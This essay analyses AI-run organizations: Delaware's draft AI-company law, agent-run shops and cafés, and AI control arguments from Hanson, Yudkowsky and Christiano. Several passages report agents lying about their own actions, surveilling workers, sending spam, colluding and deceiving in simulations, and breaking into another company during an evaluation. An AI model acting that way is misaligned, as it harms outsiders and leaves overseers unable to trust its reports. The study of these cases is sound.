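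The best-known case concerns Ooki DAO. The firm bZeroX ran software that let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies, and in 2021 its founders handed control of the software to the DAO. One founder had told the community that this would leave regulators with nobody who could comply with their demands. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, fined the founders and sued the DAO. It delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in the DAO's online forum.

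A federal judge in California ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose, and that the CFTC could sue it like any other. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay a penalty of about $644,000 and shut down its website.

The founders' plan failed, which supports Hanson's view that existing law can cope with new forms of organization. But the CFTC's theory relied on people, because it counted token holders as members if they had voted on how to run the DAO. If an AI agent made all the decisions in a company that had no members, there would be no voters for a regulator to identify.

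### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is considering a law that would allow AI-run companies, in which an AI agent makes the business decisions instead of human managers. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have their legal home in the state, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, at first only in a supervised trial. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature.

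An AIC would have exactly one member, who supplies the capital and designates an AI agent as manager. The agent runs the business and must document every action in a signed record. If the company loses its agent, the member must designate a new one within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but it must stay within the statement of purpose it files with the state. One AIC cannot own another, so nobody could stack them directly as Samuel Insull stacked holding companies. But the member can be an ordinary company, and in the trial it must be one, because individuals cannot apply.

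To count as "adequately capitalized", an AIC must meet five conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the businesses it is engaged in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets.
- It holds at least that minimum amount in cash or something close to cash.

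The draft also deals with an old difficulty in suing or prosecuting a machine, which is that fraud and many other wrongs require proof that somebody knew or intended something. A court would presume that the agent and its company know any fact that the agent possesses or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. For example, if an agent sold a used crane while its files contained a message about a cracked part, the company could not easily claim ignorance.

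"Can derive" might cover an enormous number of facts if the model was trained on much of the public internet, so a victim might argue that the company knew about any published hazard. But the presumption does not extend to the member, who may be the only party with much money. The law firm Fasken's article *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) says it is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

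### The trial and who could watch it

The trial would last 30 months, and each company would have 24 months to complete its test. A committee with ten voting members would decide whom to admit. The members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or their delegates. The governor and the Secretary of State would choose six of the other members and could dismiss them at will. Applicants could ask for exemptions from Delaware statutes, regulations and licensing rules, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it, and criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. When Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, asked which rules applicants might want to avoid, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI sandbox subcommittee, said the state would find out when people applied.

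Each applicant would have to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent, and describe its emergency measures. The committee would judge whether the plan was sufficient, but the draft does not require anyone to test whether the agent can be terminated before the company opens. The Secretary of State could suspend a company immediately, but only after learning that something was wrong. In a failure as fast as Knight Capital's, the state would depend on the member to notice and act.

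An AIC in the trial could do business only with other organizations, not sell directly to individual consumers. Before a deal, it would have to disclose who its member is, when the test will end, where to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. People outside the deal, such as someone who lives next to its warehouse, would get no such notice. Applicants would have to tell the committee about risks to these people, who would have trouble finding out what the application contained because records that companies submit to the committee would be exempt from Delaware's public records law. Officials could share the records with other agencies, auditors and grand juries.

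The draft also rules out judicial review under the state's administrative procedures law when the committee admits an applicant, refuses one or ends a test. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, would still hear disputes over an AIC's transactions. Creditors, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General could also ask the court to dissolve an AIC for cause. So a supplier who had lost money could go to court, but a neighbour who objected to the company's admission would have little chance of challenging it.

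Secrecy can delay outsiders' response. Standard Oil's trust kept its details secret for years, and Congress acted on the trusts within about two years once the public learned how they worked. Delaware's committee would have to publish a final report within six months after the last test ends, but interim reports would be optional. The law would expire 36 months after its enactment and the trial could run until that day, so legislators might have to decide whether to extend the law before reading the final report.

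### Who pays for $20 million of harm?

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $1 million. An AIC that trades industrial chemicals has $1.5 million in cash and no debts. Its agent arranges for two incompatible chemicals to be stored side by side, and the resulting fire does $20 million of damage to nearby homes. The company can pay only $1.5 million, leaving $18.5 million of the damage that it can't cover.

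Under the draft, only the AIC is responsible for its debts. If the company was adequately capitalized when the harmful act took place, the member is also not liable under agency law, which governs when one person is responsible for another's acts. If a court applied only these provisions, the homeowners would not recover the $18.5 million.

But a later provision requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the company's creditors may enforce this duty. After the fire the company owes $20 million, so it needs more than $21 million in assets to meet the conditions again. The member would have to put in more than $19.5 million. If the homeowners could enforce this duty, they would recover everything.

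The draft does not settle whether the liability shield or the duty to add capital prevails. Its principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. A member could also dissolve the AIC at any time, and any surviving claims against the member would be limited to what it received from the company after dissolution. Both facts favour the shield. But the duty to add capital would mean little if it lapsed as soon as the company needed the money. A court might compromise by applying the duty to ordinary business losses but not to a disaster.

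The member could lose its protection in several ways. If it had taken money out before the fire and left only $600,000, the company would have failed the capital test, and the homeowners could try to hold the member responsible under agency law. The member is also liable if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the statement of purpose. The draft does not protect the member from claims over its own conduct, so the homeowners might sue it for choosing an agent that it should have known was unfit to work with chemicals.

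The homeowners might also argue that $1.5 million was never enough capital for a chemical business, whatever minimum the state had set. This might be their best argument, because it relies on the draft's capital test and they would not have to prove that the member knew anything.

| Situation | Company pays | Member pays | Homeowners go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate capital; the court puts the shield first | $1.5 million | Nothing | $18.5 million |
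| Adequate capital; the court enforces the duty to add capital against a rich member | $1.5 million | $18.5 million | Nothing |
| The same, but the member is an LLC with only $2 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | $16.5 million |
| Only $600,000 in the company; the court holds a rich member responsible | $600,000 | $19.4 million | Nothing |
| A rich member used the company for a willful violation of law | $1.5 million | $18.5 million | Nothing |

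The table counts only payments to the homeowners, not legal costs. The problem in the third row would be hard to fix by rewriting the liability provisions, because the member's own owners have limited liability too. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require the member to stay that way.

### Why the shield could make accidents more likely

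The shield also affects decisions before any fire. Suppose the chance of this fire is 2 percent a year, and a $100,000-a-year monitoring system would halve it. The system prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year (1 percent of $20 million), so it is worth buying. But a member that can lose only the $1.5 million in the company reduces its own expected loss by only $15,000 a year if it buys the system, so it has a financial reason not to. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described.

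If courts enforced the duty to add capital, a rich member would save the full $200,000 by buying the system, and so would buy it. An LLC with $2 million of its own would save only $35,000 and still wouldn't buy it. A higher minimum would help, but it would have to be $20 million to cover this fire fully, which few start-ups could afford. Fasken raises the possibility of compulsory insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. An insurer that had to pay for the fire would want the monitoring system even if the member didn't. The draft allows insurance but does not require it.

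Human managers are deterred by more than the risk of losing money. Critics whom Fasken describes point out that managers also fear losing their jobs, reputations and freedom, and that they have consciences and professional duties. In an AIC, the agent has no career or liberty to lose. A member who was a person could still go to prison for committing a crime, but every member in the trial is an entity, so prosecutors would have to look for the humans behind it.

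### Visible to the law, or shielded from it?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving an AI agent a legal form makes it "legible to law", so that victims have a defined party to sue and regulators have a record of what the agent did. They believe that prohibition would fail and that, without a legal form, autonomous businesses would move offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. Callahan told a meeting in June that AI agents were already carrying out transactions with no clear party accountable when things went wrong.

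Werbach's *Agents, Inc* lists some of what the law needs before it can hold AI agents to account, including ways to identify who is responsible, trace causes, establish who had authority and, where the risks are significant, ensure there is money to pay. Delaware's draft does fairly well on identification, because each AIC must have a named member, a registration number and a human-staffed office that accepts lawsuits on its behalf. Signed records would help to trace causes and establish authority if they were accurate, but the agent would write most of them itself. Fasken asks how officials could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence against it. Fasken also describes a requirement that each agent check its plans against limits coded in advance, but the June draft has no such provision. The draft is weakest on money, because it is unclear about who pays once the company's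 own capital runs out.

Several law professors consider the shield a mistake. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", as WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia saw no overall plan for dealing with harm that AI-run companies might cause. Andrew Baker of the University of California suggested that Delaware might be trying to provide legal certainty, but thought the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

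Patibanda-Sanchez denied that the state was trying to shield anyone and said it wanted to define "where exactly liability lands". In response to worries about agents that had escaped from test environments, Callahan distinguished a technical sandbox, which contains software, from a regulatory sandbox, which supervises a business. He compared them to a firewall and a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is fair, but a fire code also requires inspections, and the public would not see the inspection reports in Delaware's trial.

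An AIC is most fairly compared with an ordinary Delaware LLC, which anyone can already form with very little money, naming a human manager and letting an AI agent do nearly all the work. Quinn describes an agent called Luna that already manages a shop in San Francisco without any new type of company. An AIC would have more capital than many small LLCs and would have to disclose what it is, both of which would help outsiders. But outsiders would lose the human manager, who might refuse to take part in wrongdoing and whom they could sue for taking part. An AIC would therefore be an improvement mainly where the LLC's manager is a figurehead, and would be worse where the manager actually supervises the agent.

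### Money, Congress and other countries

Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of state revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez said at a June meeting that a new entity form could be a "huge benefit" to that income. But each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so even 10,000 of them would bring in only $10 million, about half a percent of what companies pay now. Delaware probably has more to gain from remaining the default home for American companies, a position Texas and Nevada are contesting. For that reason, Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies.

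Some of the opposition comes from Washington. Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He feared that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he was also concerned about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, and asked for documents on Norm Ai's role. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework, and the state had declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the company. Comer gave Delaware until 9 November to respond, and the state does not seem to have made any reply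 public. The legislature returns in January 2027.

His concern about capture has some basis in the draft. The Secretary of State, who announced the plan with Norm Ai's founder, would chair the committee, run the trial day to day and set the minimum capital. An official who has promoted a new type of company may find it awkward to shut one down. None of this shows wrongdoing, and states routinely ask private lawyers to help write company law.

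Argentina's government has sent its own bill to Congress. It would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with no human shareholders required, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A human would still be liable for any debts the company could not pay. Delaware would require an owner but might not make that owner liable. If both became law, a founder who wanted to avoid paying for accidents would have a reason to choose Delaware, which fits LoPucki's argument about competition between governments.

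## What have organizations of AI agents done so far?

AI agents have been running small businesses without needing Delaware or Argentina to create a new type of company for them. The best-documented are a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and a vending business in the offices of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies how well AI can run businesses, worked on all three. These experiments can show what the agents do badly and how much they still rely on people. Because the experiments are small and closely watched, they can't show how hundreds of agents would behave together or what a company would do with nobody watching.

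### A vending business with its own chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second and more successful phase of the vending business. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's lunchroom. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run a real vending business.

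For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It let Claudius see what it had paid for its stock, check prices with a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. It added two more agents. One, Clothius, designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. The other, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive. It set sales targets for Claudius, which needed its approval for financial decisions. The business then had few losing weeks and expanded to New York and London.

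Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive, Seymour Cash. After Seymour Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash approved roughly 89 percent of requests to treat customers leniently. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence".

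Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they had many of the same blind spots. A firm that replaced its middle managers with copies of one AI would risk the same problem. Suppose a worker and a supervisor each overlook 10 percent of bad deals. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of bad deals get past both. If they overlook the same deals, 10 percent do, and the supervisor catches none of the worker's mistakes. The separate approval that Fama and Jensen value protects an organization only if the approver can see what the proposer missed.

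An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, and both Claudius and another agent, Seymour Cash, were ready to go ahead. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. The law is very obscure, and most human shopkeepers would probably have missed it too.

Claudius was also confused about who had authority. During a vote on the chief executive's name, staff persuaded it that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. Neither mistake did lasting damage, because Anthropic ran the software and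 Claudius could not pay for anything without going through a human.

Anthropic reported that making Claudius follow procedures helped most. Claudius had to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Clothius also worked out well, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Anthropic found checklists and separate roles useful for much the same reasons human firms do, which gives some support to Hanson's expectation that organizations run by software will keep familiar features such as job divisions.

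These results don't show that three agents work better than one, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions, and staff gradually lost interest in tricking Claudius. A proper test would give one agent and a group of three the same model, tools, budget and customers, and run each arrangement many times.

### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and got the permits. It gave Luna, the agent that runs the shop, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email and phone.

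The shop has lost money since it opened in April. After about five months, it had taken in roughly $20,000, the AI itself had cost about as much, and a little over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna had estimated early on that it needed to sell around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Its sales averaged about $130 a day. High prices may be one reason. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

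The true loss is probably larger than the fall in Luna's budget. If about $60,000 of the original $100,000 is left and the shop took in $20,000, Luna has spent about $60,000. Five months of rent at $7,500 a month and $20,000 for the AI make up $57,500 of that. The remaining $2,500 is not nearly enough for all the stock and the wages of three employees, so Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some costs from outside Luna's budget. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* gives a loss of $62,000 after only four months, which may include some of those costs.

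Andon Labs plans to keep the shop open for the full three years because it is an experiment, though most owners would think about closing a shop with these results. As Hanson would expect, customers have stayed away from a shop that sells little they want. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found nobody else there on a sunny weekday afternoon. But losing customers puts an organization out of business only if its backers mind losing money. An AI-run company could likewise survive without customers if its owner valued it for something other than profit, such as influence or a place to hide assets.

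Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an AI agent called Mona in charge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make and serve the coffee. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but it had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

Mona was especially bad at ordering supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed these purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The Tico Times (2026) reported that the shelf held 6,000 napkins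 and 9 litres of coconut milk that no recipe on the menu required.

Andon Labs bore the losses from nearly all of these mistakes, which fits Hanson's view that insiders suffer most of the harm when they lose control. But the agents could hardly have hurt anyone else much, because running a café badly mostly wastes food. Running a chemical warehouse badly can start a fire that burns down nearby houses.

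### An agent as a boss

Luna has been a lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that forced the shop to close for lack of staff. According to Entrepreneur, employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna never replied with anything stronger than "no worries" or "no stress". When one employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through a payment app on which it had no account.

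In August Luna dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Stan reports that Andon Labs eventually told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the firing as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss, but people prompted the decision and had the final say.

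An agent can be kind to its staff and still break the rules that protect them. Luna posted one employee's salary in a public channel and often messaged staff late at night and at weekends. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees paid attention to it. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also says that Luna made false statements about its own actions, surveilled workers and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

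Labour law still protected these workers because Andon Labs, not Luna, is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. An employee whom Luna underpaid would know whom to complain to and could sue a company with money. The case therefore gives little evidence of how workers would fare if their employer were an AI-run company that was nearly out of cash.

Petersson was pleased that Luna treated its staff well, but he also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because it was trained to be helpful and so ran its business like a friend who wants to be nice. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to choose a more ruthless model or train the niceness out, so outsiders should not count on agents to keep behaving well under competition.

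### How much people still did

| Business | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vending business, second phase | Found suppliers, set prices, took orders, designed merchandise | Handled purchases, delivered goods, stocked shelves, sorted out trouble with customers |
| San Francisco shop | Chose stock, set prices, hired staff, planned shifts, took payments | Signed the lease, got permits, employed the staff, looked after the shop, corrected breaches of labour law |
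| Stockholm café | Hired baristas, designed the menu, ordered supplies | Made and served the food and drink, worked around bad orders |

Petersson describes businesses like these as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). In each, a lead agent acts as chief executive and assigns tasks such as purchasing and customer messages to other agents. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. This is much of a manager's work, but people at Andon Labs also made decisions when they told Luna to look up its attendance policy and then approved the dismissal.

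The shop's employees also make some decisions. One clerk told a reporter that it is "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. When Luna, the AI manager, tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still considers it a decent manager. Another employee, Kaia Rivera, said she has to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgets things.

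We can therefore learn little from these businesses about organizations that hardly need people. The shop has three human employees to serve very few customers, and a team of researchers reads the messages between the employees and their manager, Luna. The staff have kept the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose, because Luna cannot lift a box or stop a shoplifter without them. A clerk who ignores Luna's unreasonable instructions could also ignore illegal ones.

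The shop is also much easier for outsiders to inspect than most firms. Screens on the wall show its sales to the dollar, and reporters can walk in and question the clerk. Andon Labs wants the public to know how well AI can run a business, so it has a reason to publish the agents' mistakes. Someone using agents for fraud would have a reason to hide it, so we would be less likely to hear about it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents comic failures relative to businesses that succeeded quietly or did harm.

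### Online businesses that need no staff

Agents have so far done poorly at running online businesses, though these avoid much of the physical work that Luna and Mona leave to people and so should suit agents better. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came up with their own business ideas and tried to make as much profit as possible from real customers. All fifteen businesses listed lost money. Together they made twelve sales and lost $2,742, or about $183 each. The largest loss was $503, at a seller of same-day funeral programmes that found two buyers, and the smallest was $18, at a business that sold nothing.

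Another start-up, Bottleneck Labs, instead gave an agent an existing business, a simple iPhone app, to run for 24 hours. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447* describes the agent, called Saul, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Saul had its own computer with full administrator access, an email address, $350 and no limit on its use of the model. It was told to grow the business as much as possible, immediately. It took 1,129 actions with its tools, about one every 77 seconds.

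The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, while Saul's cash fell to $250.50. Some of Saul's engineering impressed the company, and the agent made several legitimate improvements to the app. But it spent much of the day searching for a way to reach customers, and the company also reports that Saul lied and sent spam.

The spam is the most relevant part for outsiders, even though it did little harm, because it reached people who had no dealings with the business. An agent that costs its owner a few hundred dollars a day can bother a great many such people, and Saul did not need to be good at business to do so. Competition removes firms that cannot cover their costs, but a new firm can annoy or cheat strangers before it runs out of money, and someone can start another the next day.

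One 24-hour run cannot show what Saul would have done over a year, and the instruction to grow "now" probably encouraged shortcuts. New businesses run by people also often take more than a day to find a customer. The fifteen online businesses are stronger evidence because models from three companies all failed to make money, but fifteen is a small sample, and most human start-ups also begin with losses.

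### From simulation to real companies

Agents have done much better in simulations. In late 2024 Andon Labs released Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. Every model failed at first, according to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*. The best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI to report an ongoing financial cybercrime and declared that its business was metaphysically impossible. By May 2025 Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human score, and later models kept improving. By the end of 2025 leading models could also run a real vending machine at a profit.

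The shop and the café lost money after that, so success with a vending machine did not carry over to a business with rent, staff and a choice of what to sell. Andon Labs reports that the quality of both improved as newer models came out, but it gives no profit figures. The simulations are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how soon an agent could keep a real company in business, because real customers can lie, stay away, or ask for a contract that turns out to be illegal.

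The version of the simulation in which several agents compete is more worrying for outsiders. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, the agents sometimes colluded and behaved deceptively. Cowen and Hanson both expect rivalry between AI systems to protect people, but rivals that agree on a price provide much less protection. The simulation shows that agents can collude without an owner telling them to act as one group. It doesn't show that they would do the same where a competition regulator could fine their owners, because the simulated market had no police or courts.

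Anthropic used these findings when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, which then behaved less deceptively. This is roughly how Hanson expects people to learn to control AI, by watching systems in use and correcting them. The correction came quickly, within two or three model versions. But it depended on a lab looking for the problem and telling Anthropic about it, and on Anthropic choosing to respond, which no outsider could have required.

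In another experiment, in April 2026, copies of Claude traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. They agreed 186 deals for goods worth about $4,000 in total, with no human involved in the bargaining. Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, and the results differed markedly, but the participants could not tell. The deals averaged about $21, so nobody lost much. But customers who don't know their agent got a bad price have no reason to switch agents, so competition cannot correct the problem, just as it could not at Volkswagen.

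On 14 September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, to other people. Pion lets an owner hand a company over to agents that have access to its email, phone, bank account and web browser. It is a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs has announced no figures on how well other people's companies have done with it. Luna's results suggest that many of the first ones will lose money. Still, a product meant to run any company came less than two years after the first simulation, which every model failed, and that gap is shorter than any of the historical response lags.

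Pion will also change who knows about the agents' failures. Andon Labs wants to learn from many more experiments than it could run itself, and it says automated monitoring of the agents is its highest priority. That monitoring may well protect the owners, and perhaps some strangers. But the owners will have less reason than a research lab to publish their agents' mistakes, and a neighbour or customer will usually see only the company's name, its website and whoever answers the phone.

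## Who is harmed when an organization gets out of control?

Hanson expects the harm from most AI failures to stay close to the organizations that use the AI, much as Luna's bad purchases mostly cost Andon Labs money. *An Outside View of AI Control* compares software that does narrow tasks with ordinary machines. When the software in a lift fails, for example, it mostly hurts the people who use the lift. He makes an exception for weapons, which harm their victims more when the software is good.

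He worries more about broad tasks such as management and governance, but he expects failures to stay local even there. People who let an AI choose whom they date may have bad dates. Investors may lose their money if their firm lets an AI make its main decisions. Citizens whose police ask an AI whom to jail may be jailed, or become victims of crimes that nobody deterred.

Hanson also argues that most of what organizations lose to agency costs goes to inefficiency and comfortable jobs for people who contribute little, rather than building up as anyone's wealth. Total costs still fall over time, so he expects people to get more of what they want than before.

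Hanson's examples support the claim that the harm stays local, but not the stronger claim that it falls on insiders. He uses "local" to cover everyone connected to an organization, and most of those people are outsiders. For example, someone the police jail by mistake didn't found the police force and can't switch to another one. Failures could therefore stay local even if outsiders suffered nearly all of the harm. Hanson also concedes that people coordinate on an increasingly global scale, which makes local effects larger. He calls this a modest reason for everyone to become slowly more concerned about problems elsewhere.

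### Foom, the exception Hanson accepts

In 1965 I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) identifies the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Suppose a redesign adds 10 points to an AI's ability, and each added point lets it find another half a point in the next round. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20. If each added point instead leads to 1.2 more, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and keep growing until something else limits them.

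High returns alone would not produce foom, because rivals might get them too. Yudkowsky separately discusses whether an intelligence explosion would be local or spread across the economy. Suppose a project starts with one ten-thousandth of the combined ability of the rest of the world. If it doubles its ability every week while everyone else stands still, it overtakes the rest in 14 weeks. If the others copy its discoveries and also double every week, it stays at one ten-thousandth of their combined ability.

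The argument for disaster also depends on a claim about goals. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, fear that designers would give such a system a goal that leaves out much of what people care about, and that the system would pursue it in ways nobody had anticipated. By then, nobody could sue, boycott or overpower it. Hanson accepts that in that case safety would depend on the initial design, and that outsiders would have good reason to worry early if foom might come soon.

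Hanson considers foom unlikely because most innovation comes in small steps and spreads across many firms and places. Humans did displace other human-like species, but he thinks this happened because those species couldn't share innovations well. Since then, most of the world has gained from even the largest inventions. Critics reply that our species began as a few thousand people in one region and took over the planet, so a small group has pulled ahead before. Rivals can copy AI models cheaply, which supports Hanson's view, but a laboratory that kept its best model secret would be harder to copy.

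An intelligence explosion could also put outsiders in great danger even if no single project pulls ahead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Possible results include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, both of which could harm people who had no part in building the AI.

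### Harm to people the organization does not pay

Insiders will spend less to prevent harm when they expect to bear less of it. Suppose an AI system creates an expected loss of 100, and the firm's owners would bear 10 percent of it. They would spend at most 10 to remove the risk, though society as a whole would gain from removing it at any cost below 100. If removing the risk costs 30, the owners save money by leaving it in place, and everyone else still faces an expected loss of 90.

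A real firm would probably choose among several partial precautions:

| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Owners' share of that | Do the owners buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 2 | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| Constant monitoring | 8 | 40 | 4 | No |
| A safer design | 10 | 20 | 2 | No |

All three precautions together cost 20 and prevent the whole loss of 100, so society should want them all. The owners buy only the tests, because the other two precautions would not save them money. They could honestly call themselves careful, but the remaining expected loss is 60, and other people bear 54 of it.

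Hanson in effect claims that owners bear a large share of the harm. Courts can raise that share, but companies without enough capital cannot pay in full, so the owners' share falls as the harm grows. A firm worth 10 can bear all of a loss of 5 but only 1 percent of a loss of 1,000. Hanson's claim is therefore most accurate for small failures, which are the ones people have seen most often.

The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. Luna's and Mona's small losses fell mostly on Andon Labs, but Saul's spam reached strangers. The testing organization METR reported that in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Although OpenAI had good reason to prevent this, its agents still harmed another firm during a test, before any customer had bought anything. None of these cases gives a reliable figure for the insiders' share of the harm,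 but they show that an agent can affect strangers even when its owner intended only an experiment. This makes Hanson's comparison with a lift less convincing.

### Many organizations on the same model

The economy can absorb a firm's failure fairly easily if its rivals keep working, but the firm and its rivals may depend on the same supplier. The cloud computing service AWS had an outage on 20 October 2025, and Woods (2025), in a presentation on misbehaving AI agents, counts three more outages within about a month, including at Azure and Cloudflare. He describes how a breakdown in one layer of such infrastructure can deprive many "unrelated" organizations of critical services.

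Firms that run on the same few AI models could all fail at once. Suppose ten firms deliver medicine to a city's pharmacies. Each can use a popular model that breaks down one day in 100, or one of many less popular models that each break down two days in 100. Every firm has reason to choose the popular model, but if they all do, the city gets no deliveries on three or four days a year. If each firm instead used a different one of the less popular models, and the models broke down independently, the chance that five or more firms would fail on a given day would be less than one in a million.

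No firm in this example is careless. Each has made its own failures rarer, but patients are worse off because all ten firms chose the same model. When it fails, patients can't turn to a competitor, so competition doesn't restrain the firms either. The model's developer can fix a flaw for all ten firms at once, but only after someone has found it, so this doesn't help with the first failure.

### Christiano: systems that get what people measure

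*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential account of how AI could cause a global disaster without rapid self-improvement ("foom"). Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well, so it favours goals that people can measure quickly. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents, and an investor can measure wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources.

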